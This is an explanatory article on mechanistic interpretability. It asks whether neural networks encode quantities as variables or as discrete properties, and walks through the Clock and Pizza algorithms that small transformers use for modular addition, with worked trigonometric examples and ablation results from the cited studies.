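# Variables, properties and downstream use: how later computation bears on what a neural network encodes

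## Properties, variables and two ways of telling them apart

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the output by examining those numbers and the operations the layers perform on them. Researchers often find that the numbers form shapes when plotted. For instance, a language model's numbers for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) treats this result as the standard example.

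A circle like this has at least two explanations. The network may encode something like an angle that later layers can add to. Or it may encode seven separate labels that happen to sit in a ring, while later layers only check which label is present. The plot looks the same either way, so it is an open question whether the difference lies in the shape or in how the rest of the network uses it.

### The working vocabulary

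An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position in its input. For example, when a model processes "It was noon on Friday", the word "Friday" has an activation at every layer. Researchers treat the numbers in an activation as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. This space has hundreds of dimensions in small language models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

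Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, which at any depth is the sum of the word's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. If an early layer adds numbers that mark "Friday" as a day, those numbers stay in the sum, where any later layer can read them, unless some layer cancels them.

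One could also rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Single coordinates of the stream therefore have no special standing, and researchers look for *directions* instead. On the common working assumption that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out, an activation $a$ is a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$a = \sum_i f_i\,\phi_i,$$

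where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. If a model had a direction for "French text", its weight would be large on a page of Proust and close to zero on a page of Dickens. A circle needs two directions, one for each axis of the plane it lies in.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train, separately from the network, to predict something from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from its activations. A good score shows that the probe can extract the parts of speech, but not that the network uses them. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations. Deleting a property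 with a high probe score did not reliably cause a large loss of performance.

The output layer gives each possible output a score, called its *logit*, before one is selected. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", the logit for "Paris" should be much higher than the logit for "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring an intervention's effect by the difference between two such logits.

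*Activation patching* is an intervention of this sort. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with landmarks in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" goes up and the logit for "Rome" goes down, the overwritten activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same procedure locates where the model holds information about the prompt's language. Researchers can also patch in an activation they constructed themselves instead of one produced by a prompt.

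### Two encodings, two criteria

A *property encoding* is an activation that records which of several discrete categories applies. For the number 47, the categories might be "is 47", "ends in 7" or "is odd". A *variable encoding* is an activation that records the value of a quantity, such as an angle or a count, in a form that allows operations like adding and comparing. If a network encodes 47 this way, a step of fixed size and direction might lead from 47 to 48, and also from 12 to 13. If the values were arranged along a curve, the step would be a rotation. Researchers call a curve or surface along which a quantity varies smoothly a *manifold*.

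*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) adopts a closely related distinction from earlier work, between a "higher-level concept", such as the number system, which belongs to a whole manifold, and a "lower-level concept", such as one particular number.

The same activations can fit both descriptions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text, finds that the counts lie along a continuous curve. It also finds ten discrete features, two or three of them active at a time, from which one can rebuild the curve quite accurately. The activations can therefore be described as a count or as ten overlapping categories, depending on whether one starts from the curve or the features.

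The word "allows" in the definition of a variable encoding can be read in two ways. Under the *geometry criterion*, what a network encodes depends only on how its activations are arranged. The network has a variable if that arrangement would let some simple operation add to the quantity, even if nothing in the network performs the operation. Under the *use criterion*, what a network encodes depends on what its readers compute. A *reader* is any later component (an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, the output layer) that takes the activation as input. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same distinction between information in a usable format and information that a system actually uses.

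The geometry criterion is convenient because it requires only the activations. It is also intuitively appealing, since an arrangement of the seven days around a ring in calendar order seems unlikely to be an accident. But the order can have a cause that has nothing to do with later layers. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which similar shapes arise from statistical regularities in the training data.

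### A clock with two readers

Take a small network whose task is to add three hours on a twelve-hour clock. Its early layers place hour $h$ at an angle of $30h$ degrees on a circle, so that the activation is the point

$$(x, y) = (\cos 30h^\circ,\ \sin 30h^\circ).$$

(Angles run anticlockwise from the horizontal axis, as in school trigonometry. A real clock face runs the other way, but nothing depends on that.)

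Reader A rotates the point by 90 degrees, which it can do by taking $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. Ninety degrees is three hours, so the result is the point for $h + 3$. Because the hours lie on a circle, wrapping around at twelve needs no extra step. Two o'clock, at 60 degrees, goes to 150 degrees, which is five o'clock. Eleven o'clock, at 330 degrees, goes to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

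Reader B has twelve stored points, one for each whole hour, and a table with twelve lines. It compares the incoming point with every stored hour $k$ by computing

$$x\cos 30k^\circ + y\sin 30k^\circ = \cos\big(30(h-k)^\circ\big),$$

which is largest for the nearest hour. It then looks up that hour and returns the answer in the table: 2 gives 5, 11 gives 2, and so on.

On the twelve whole hours A and B agree without exception. They come apart once the point lies between two hours.

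| Hour in | Angle | Activation (x, y) | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 5 | 5 |
| 2.4 | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) | 5.4 | 5 |
| 2.6 | 78° | (0.21, 0.98) | 5.6 | 6 |
| 3 | 90° | (0.00, 1.00) | 6 | 6 |

Both networks have the same geometry, because the circle exists before either reader uses it. Their ordinary behaviour is also the same, as long as only whole hours come in. By the geometry criterion, both networks must therefore be classified the same way, presumably as holding the hour as a variable. By the use criterion, only the network with reader A holds the hour as a variable, while the network with reader B holds twelve properties, "is 1" to "is 12", which happen to be laid out in a circle.

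B depends little on the layout. If the early layers assigned the twelve hours to the twelve positions at random, and B's stored points moved to match, B would still answer every whole hour correctly. Reader A would fail, because no single rotation would take every hour to the hour three later. A relies on the fact that 2 lies next to 3, while for B this only affects what happens to points that belong to no hour.

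A and B are not the only possibilities. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, which represents the months on a circle. According to the paper, when the model is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as plain numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It could in principle have rotated the circle by half instead. So a real network can represent the months on a circle without using the circle to do the addition.

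### What each reader predicts

A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that the difference between A and B doesn't matter if no input is ever 2.4. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, grant that for one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time, it is hard to demand more than a causal account that fits. But they add that researchers are almost never in that position. People who study a network have seen only a small sample of its behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training.

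Suppose that the clock's training examples left out seven o'clock, but the early layers still put 7 in its proper place on the circle. A reader that learned to rotate the circle by three hours and a reader that learned a lookup table could both fit the other eleven hours, but they would differ on 7. The first will answer 10, which is correct. The second has no entry for 7, so it will use the entry for 6 or 8, which are equally close, and answer 9 or 11.

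There is some evidence that this carries over to language models, though less than one would like. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located the intermediate values of an algorithm inside language models and found that this helped to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. In their example, the task is to judge whether a price falls between two numbers, and the altered version uses a currency the researchers had not used before.

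### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers do not know in advance which later parts of a network read a given structure. A study can provide four kinds of evidence: the pattern of the network's errors, its response to intermediate values, the effect of removing the structure, and the operation itself, as found in the weights or neurons.

Errors are the easiest evidence to collect, because one can do so without looking inside the network. If a fault in reader A makes it rotate by 60 degrees instead of 90, every hour comes out one hour too early. A fault in one line of B's table makes only one of the twelve hours wrong. Random disturbances also affect the two readers differently. If the point for two o'clock moves forward by 10 degrees, A is wrong by a third of an hour and B is still exactly right. If it moves by 20 degrees, A is wrong by two thirds of an hour and B by a whole hour. This second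 difference disappears if a later layer rounds to the nearest hour, because A's answers to both disturbances then match B's.

To test intermediate values, the researcher constructs activations between the known ones, patches them in, and observes the output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a procedure for quantities such as temperature. The researcher sorts the activations into five to ten bins by value, averages each bin, places five to ten evenly spaced points on the line between consecutive averages, and patches these points one at a time into a single base prompt. The output should change gradually for a reader like A and in steps for a reader like B. Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this type on the weekday circle because they doubted what they call the "continuous manifold assumption", that every point on a fitted curve stands for some meaningful value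 of the concept.

Rounding hides the difference between the readers here too, because a network that has to name a whole hour will turn A's 5.4 into "5" and its 5.6 into "6", which are B's answers. We can still distinguish the readers by their logits. Suppose the output layer scores each hour by the cosine of its angle to the reader's result. As the input moves from 2 to 3, the logit for "6" rises smoothly from 0.87 to 1 under reader A, but under reader B it stays at 0.87 until the input passes 2.5 and then jumps to 1. Another worry is that the network may never produce the constructed activations on its own, in which case its response to them would be an unimportant accident. Gupta and colleagues therefore call a representation continuous only if intermediate activations occur naturally and affect later behaviour as intermediate values should.

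In the clock network, removing the structure means collapsing the circle so that every hour has the same activation. Both readers then fail, so the test cannot distinguish A from B, though it is a good way to find out whether anything downstream needs the circle and would expose a case like the months in Llama. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can establish that a component affects the behaviour without establishing what the component does. The paper proposes stating the supposed operation in advance and deriving from it which later quantities should change, and how. For A, the prediction would be that shifting the input by 12 degrees shifts the result by 12 degrees.

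Removing a component can also have a weak effect because networks sometimes have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda mention, the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The disabled component then looks less important than it is, although they add that the remaining 30 per cent is usually still large enough to detect. They also warn that copying an activation into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while corrupting it in an intact run tests whether it is necessary, and an activation can pass either test and fail the other.

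That leaves the operation itself. Reader A's weights would contain the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and reader B's would contain twelve detectors with an answer attached to each. Someone who can read this off the network hardly needs the other tests, though even here there is a catch, since a bank of detectors can turn out to perform a rotation between them. The greater obstacle is size. Elhage and colleagues confined their 2021 analysis to transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, on which they had made much less progress. Small networks with one narrow arithmetical task are where a complete reading of the weights has the best chance.

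## Adding angles: the Clock algorithm in small transformers

Addition modulo $p$ is a task of this kind. Sums wrap around to 0 at $p$, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They concluded from its weights and activations that it turns both numbers into angles and adds the angles.

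The network takes three tokens as input: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and it outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Every number is a separate token with its own *embedding*, the list of 128 values that represents it when it enters the residual stream. The input doesn't indicate that 8 comes after 7, so any order among the embeddings has to come from training.

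There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Grokking was the paper's main subject, and the researchers wanted to identify the algorithm so that they could track how it formed.

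Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, had already found a circle in a similar transformer that added modulo 53. They plotted the numbers' embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most. The plot showed no pattern while the network was right only on its training pairs, but the embeddings lay on a circle when it began to get unseen pairs right. The timing suggests that the circle matters, but it doesn't explain how later layers compute a sum from two points on it.

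### From two angles to a third

The explanation that Nanda and colleagues proposed runs as follows. Choose a whole number $k$, the *frequency*, and let $w = 360^\circ \times k/p$. The embedding places $a$ at the angle $wa$ on a circle and $b$ at the angle $wb$, as the points

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa) \quad\text{and}\quad (\cos wb,\ \sin wb).$$

The network now needs the point at the angle $w(a+b)$. Reader A in the twelve-hour clock always added three hours, so one fixed matrix was enough. Here the size of the turn depends on $b$, and the entries of the matrix must come from $b$'s embedding:

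$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos w(a+b)\\ \sin w(a+b)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos wb & -\sin wb\\ \sin wb & \cos wb\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa\\ \sin wa\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplied out, these are the addition formulas of school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

So the network has to multiply numbers computed from $a$ by numbers computed from $b$. This is awkward because a layer's weights can only scale its inputs and add them up.

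Finally, the network scores every candidate answer $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. This step needs no multiplication of inputs. For each $c$, the numbers $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants, so they can simply be weights.

Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication. Most people now call it the Clock algorithm, a name introduced in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

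Take 8 + 6 modulo 12 with $k = 1$. The number 8 lies at 240 degrees, at the point (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 lies at 180 degrees, at (−1, 0). The addition formulas give

$$\cos:\ (-0.5)(-1)-(-0.866)(0)=0.5,$$
$$\sin:\ (-0.866)(-1)+(-0.5)(0)=0.866.$$

The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. This matches the sum of the angles, since 240 + 180 = 420, or one full turn plus 60 degrees. The logit for $c = 2$ is therefore 1. The logit is 0.866 for $c = 3$, which is 30 degrees away, and −1 for $c = 8$, which is 180 degrees away.

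### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours at $k = 1$ are 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer.

Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 places the numbers on the same 113 points of the circle, but in a different order. At $k = 14$, each step from one number to the next moves 14 points around the circle, so eight steps move 112 points, one short of a full turn. An answer off by one is now easy to reject, but an answer off by eight scores 0.998.

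The network gets round this by using several circles and adding up their scores. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies that mattered in their main network, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and called them its *key frequencies*. The table gives the score of a wrong answer on each circle, and the total if all five have equal weight. (In the real network the weights differ somewhat.)

| Answer off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
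|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle. The number of circles needed to give it a comfortable lead over the other answers grows slowly with the modulus $p$. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a number of randomly drawn frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough to give this lead with high probability. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about this rate. A network can get the right answer with one frequency, but the lead is then tiny, and such networks are rare.

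### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a Fourier transform to the embeddings, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. For 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies. Random embeddings would contain a little of each, but the trained embeddings had sizeable components at only six, five of which were the key frequencies. The attention scores and the activations of the individual neurons they plotted also rose and fell in regular waves as $a$ and $b$ varied.

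They then studied the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the network uses the algorithm, this matrix should read only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. A matrix built from these ten directions matched the real one with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the real matrix's size.

What do the neurons supply along these directions? For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

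$$44.6\cos wa\cos wb-43.6\sin wa\sin wb.$$

This is very nearly a multiple of the addition formula for $\cos w(a+b)$, including the minus sign. For each of the ten directions, a single $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ term explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. A weighted sum of five $\cos w(a+b-c)$ terms explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

Different neurons also handle different frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing the sines and cosines of one frequency and their pairwise products explained over 85 per cent of the variance. Each of these neurons feeds the logits only at its own frequency.

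A good fit could still miss whatever the network relies on, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the test loss. Loss is near zero when the network is confidently right and 4.73 when it guesses at random among 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
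| Keep only the $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

The third row is the most informative because it tests more than whether the network needs the structure. When the researchers kept only the two functions that the algorithm requires and discarded everything else the neurons computed, the loss fell by 77 per cent.

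The result held in other training runs. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, and removing those frequencies made them perform worse than chance. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. Among the networks they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), all those that generalised used some version of the algorithm.

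### The multiplication

Researchers have documented well that the embeddings contain the angles of $a$ and $b$, and that the neurons' output contains the cosine and sine of their sum. They have largely inferred the multiplication in between from these two findings.

The attention layer is where the authors came closest to seeing it. A head divides its attention between the two numbers, with a share $A$ for $a$ and the remainder, $1 - A$, for $b$. They found that, to a close approximation,

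$$A = \tfrac12+\alpha(\cos wa-\cos wb)+\beta(\sin wa-\sin wb),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The head's output is a mixture of what it takes from $a$ and what it takes from $b$, in these proportions. If it takes the cosines, the output is

$$A\cos wa+(1-A)\cos wb=\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb)+(A-\tfrac12)(\cos wa-\cos wb).$$

Since $A - \tfrac12$ contains $\cos wa - \cos wb$, the last part contains $\cos wa\cos wb$, one of the products in the addition formulas.

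Two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two together amplify the embeddings and compute no products. On this account, the MLP layer must compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, but the 2023 paper doesn't show how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of the MLP analysis as a whole, arguing that it describes the layer's inputs and outputs but leaves the layer itself a black box.

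There is strong evidence that the later layers compute the right function of the two angles, which is enough if that is all we require of them. But most of the evidence is missing for the more specific claim that they do it by multiplying sines and cosines.

### An angle with 113 values

The embeddings encode each number as a variable several times over by the geometry criterion, since each frequency supplies a circle on which adding is a rotation. They mostly meet the use criterion too, because the later layers combine the angles. But the later layers made significant use of only five of the six sizeable frequencies in the embeddings. The sixth circle has the same geometry as the others, but by the use criterion it encodes no variable, or at most a very faint one.

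The criteria also disagree about the sum. The output layer compares the incoming point with a stored point for each of the 113 answers. Like reader B, it doesn't depend on their order around the circle. So the step that combines $a$ and $b$ uses them as angles, while the output layer uses the result as one of 113 candidates.

One might object that nothing here is really an angle, since only 113 values occur and a table could list every sum. The computation even starts with a table, the embedding, which has one entry per number.

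A stricter reader could reply that operating on an angle means also responding correctly to the angles between those of the whole numbers. The Clock formulas hold for any angle. If we give the twelve-hour Clock 8.5 and 6 instead of 8 and 6, the formulas add 255 and 180 degrees to get 75, halfway between 2 and 3, and the logits for 2 and 3 tie at 0.966. But the measurements on the real network come only from the 113 numbers that occur, so its neurons could follow the formulas for those numbers and depart from them elsewhere.

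Liu and colleagues came close to testing this in a much simpler network, which adds two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder. They recorded the decoder's top answer over a grid of points, including many that no pair of numbers produces. For addition modulo 11, the plane divided into wedges, each with a single answer. The decoder therefore behaves in an orderly way between the points that pairs of numbers produce. But recording only the top answer rounds off the decoder's scores, so the map can't show whether they change gradually or in jumps.

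With several circles, it is not even clear what the in-between values are. Modulo 113, half of 17 is 65, because 65 + 65 = 130 = 17 + 113. The point for 8.5 coincides with the point for 65 on the circles for frequencies 14, 42 and 52, but is directly opposite it on the other two. No number in the task produces this combination, so if the network gave a strange answer to an activation for 8.5, I doubt that would show it wasn't adding angles.

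A quantity with finitely many values can still be a variable, because the definition requires operations such as addition, not a continuum. It is enough for one rule to cover all the values that occur. Here, raising $a$ by 1 turns the result by $w$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A table with 12,769 entries has no such constraint, since one could change any entry without changing the rest. This network seems to have memorised first and learned the rule later. For roughly its first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies, which gave it no way to work out the other 70 per cent.

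A network can add unseen pairs correctly even if its decoder is only a table with one line per sum. When the simple network of Liu and colleagues learns ordinary addition, it spaces its embeddings evenly along a line, so the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned to answer 14 for one pair will therefore answer 14 for the other, so the generalisation comes from the step that adds the embeddings.

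### What later work kept and what it changed

Later work supports the finding that these networks use waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 study of two-layer networks, also finds Fourier features and explains why neurons specialise. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the starting weights determine which one dominates. Zhong and colleagues, working modulo 59, reduced the embeddings of a standard transformer to three circles, and the transformer still got every answer right. When they kept only one circle, its accuracy did not depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ were, as the Clock formula predicts.

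The same paper gave evidence that training does not always lead to the Clock. When attention was fixed at equal weights, networks used the circle differently, in what the authors called the Pizza algorithm. Only about a third of all their one-layer transformers met a strict standard for circular embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still summarises the 2023 result as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition.

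Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If attention had already added the angles, the signals entering the neurons at one frequency should lie on a circle. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, these signals filled a disc, as they would if attention had only added the two embeddings.

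The two groups may disagree partly because they measured at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs. A neuron can receive a sum of two waves and still output products of them, because its response is not linear. For instance, squaring $x + y$ gives a term in $xy$. The later experiments also used modulus 59, so they do not directly test the two heads that seemed to multiply in the modulus-113 network.

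## The same circle read differently: the Pizza algorithm and approximate cosets

Networks with fixed attention also learn to add, so there must be a way to add on a circle without the Clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues found it by comparing two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. The other gave $a$ and $b$ equal, fixed attention weights, so attention could only add up what it took from their embeddings. Both networks put the numbers on circles and got every sum right.

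The fixed-attention network used the Pizza algorithm. This algorithm uses points all over the inside of the circle, like toppings on a pizza, while the Clock uses points on the rim.

### Averaging two points

The first step is the same as in the Clock: the embedding puts $a$ at the angle $wa$ and $b$ at the angle $wb$. The network then averages the two points. By the formulas for adding two cosines or two sines, the midpoint is

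$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint's direction gives half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. If the cosine in front is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre.

The network needs the whole sum, so it has to double the angle. This also removes the ambiguity about the side, because twice 180 degrees is a full turn. The result is

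$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\big(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b)\big).$$

The output layer compares this point with a stored point for each answer $c$, as in the Clock, and the logit is

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

In the earlier example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 with $k = 1$, the numbers lie at 240 and 180 degrees. Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), at 210 degrees and 0.866 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The logits for 2, 3 and 8 are 0.866, 0.75 and −0.866. These are the Clock's logits multiplied by 0.866.

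Other pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 11 and 3 | 30° | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | none | 0.00 |
| 9 and 5 | 210° | 0.50 |
| 8 and 6 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 7 and 7 | 210° | 1.00 |

Each of the twelve answers has its own line. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, so the network can find the answer from the slice a point falls in.

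The doubling requires something non-linear, but much less than multiplication. The neurons in these networks apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Two of them together can produce an absolute value, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. For any angle $t$,

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

with an error of at most 0.17. For a midpoint $(x, y)$, the first coordinate of the doubled point is therefore roughly $|x| - |y|$. The second is roughly $(|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt2$, which is the same formula with the axes turned by 45 degrees. For 8 + 6 these come to 0.317 and 0.612, a point at 62.6 degrees. This is slightly off, but two o'clock is still the nearest hour.

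Trained networks use more than four absolute values. Zhong and colleagues read the weights of a simpler network without attention and found 44 neurons serving one of its circles. Together they closely approximated a wave at twice the angle.

### Opposite numbers

The table shows the algorithm's weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, though their sums are 8, 10 and 0. Every logit from this circle is zero for all of these pairs. The Clock correctly adds 1 and 7, since 30 + 210 = 240 degrees, which is eight o'clock.

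No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, because 59 is odd, but some pairs come close, and then a small error in the midpoint can change the answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of $a - b$. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others.

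The fixed-attention network compensated for the weakness with a second set of circles, one at twice the frequency of each of its three main circles. In the twelve-hour example this would be the circle for $k = 2$, where 1 and 7 both lie at 60 degrees, so their midpoint is on the rim. The output layer reads this midpoint with its sign reversed, as if it were at 240 degrees, where 8 lies on the main circle.

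The extra circles hardly mattered in the trained network. Removing them reduced accuracy only to 99.7 per cent, and keeping them alone gave 16.7 per cent. (The paper doesn't explain why the three main circles score 99.7 per cent here and 91.4 per cent in the other test.) The researchers conjecture that the extra circles form early in training, when they are useful, and that weight decay later makes them redundant. As with the sixth circle in the modulus-113 network, you can't tell from their shape how little they contribute.

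### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that don't require a full reading of the weights. One uses the *gradient* of a logit, which describes how the logit would change with a small change to each number in an embedding. The Pizza algorithm depends only on the average of the two embeddings, so changing $a$'s embedding slightly has the same effect as making the same change to $b$'s. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on where the other number lies. *Gradient symmetry* is the average similarity of the two gradients, and 100 per cent means that they always point in the same direction.

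The other measure, *distance irrelevance*, is based on how the logit of the correct answer varies. In the Pizza algorithm this logit depends on the midpoint's distance from the centre, which varies with $a - b$. Distance irrelevance is the spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that $a - b$ accounts for almost all of the variation.

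| Test | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The fixed-attention network matches the Pizza algorithm's predictions very closely. The standard network fits a pure Clock less well. A pure Clock's gradient symmetry would average about zero over all pairs.

The researchers also tested the two logit formulas on each of the fixed-attention network's three main circles in isolation. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits each time, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Without the comparison, 75 per cent could have been mistaken for decent support for the Clock, because the formulas differ by a single factor and the wrong one still fits fairly well.

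The researchers mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks tended to learn the Pizza algorithm when attention was mostly fixed and the Clock when it was mostly learned, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to switch to the Clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while an attention head still assigns only one number to each position. After several tries, they also found a very wide network with ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

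### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran every pair of numbers through the MLP layer and showed that it doubles the angle. To learn how the layer's weights do this, Yip and colleagues studied fixed-attention networks that also add modulo 59. They found that each neuron takes its input mostly from one circle. That input is largest when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, $\varphi$, and the neuron's output most raises the logits of answers near the angle $2\varphi$.

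Suppose there are twelve such neurons, with directions 30 degrees apart. The midpoint for 8 + 6 is at 210 degrees, so the neuron for 210 degrees has the strongest response, 0.87. The neurons for 180 and 240 degrees respond at 0.75, those for 150 and 270 degrees respond at 0.43, and the rest do not respond. The strongest neuron favours the answer at 60 degrees. The next two favour 0 and 120 degrees, and the last two favour 300 and 180 degrees. Each pair is symmetrical about 60 degrees, so the total is largest at 60 degrees, the correct answer.

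With more and more neurons, evenly spread, the sum approaches an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}-\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc-2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The angles here are in radians. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum, like estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. In the researchers' main network, the error was 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size.

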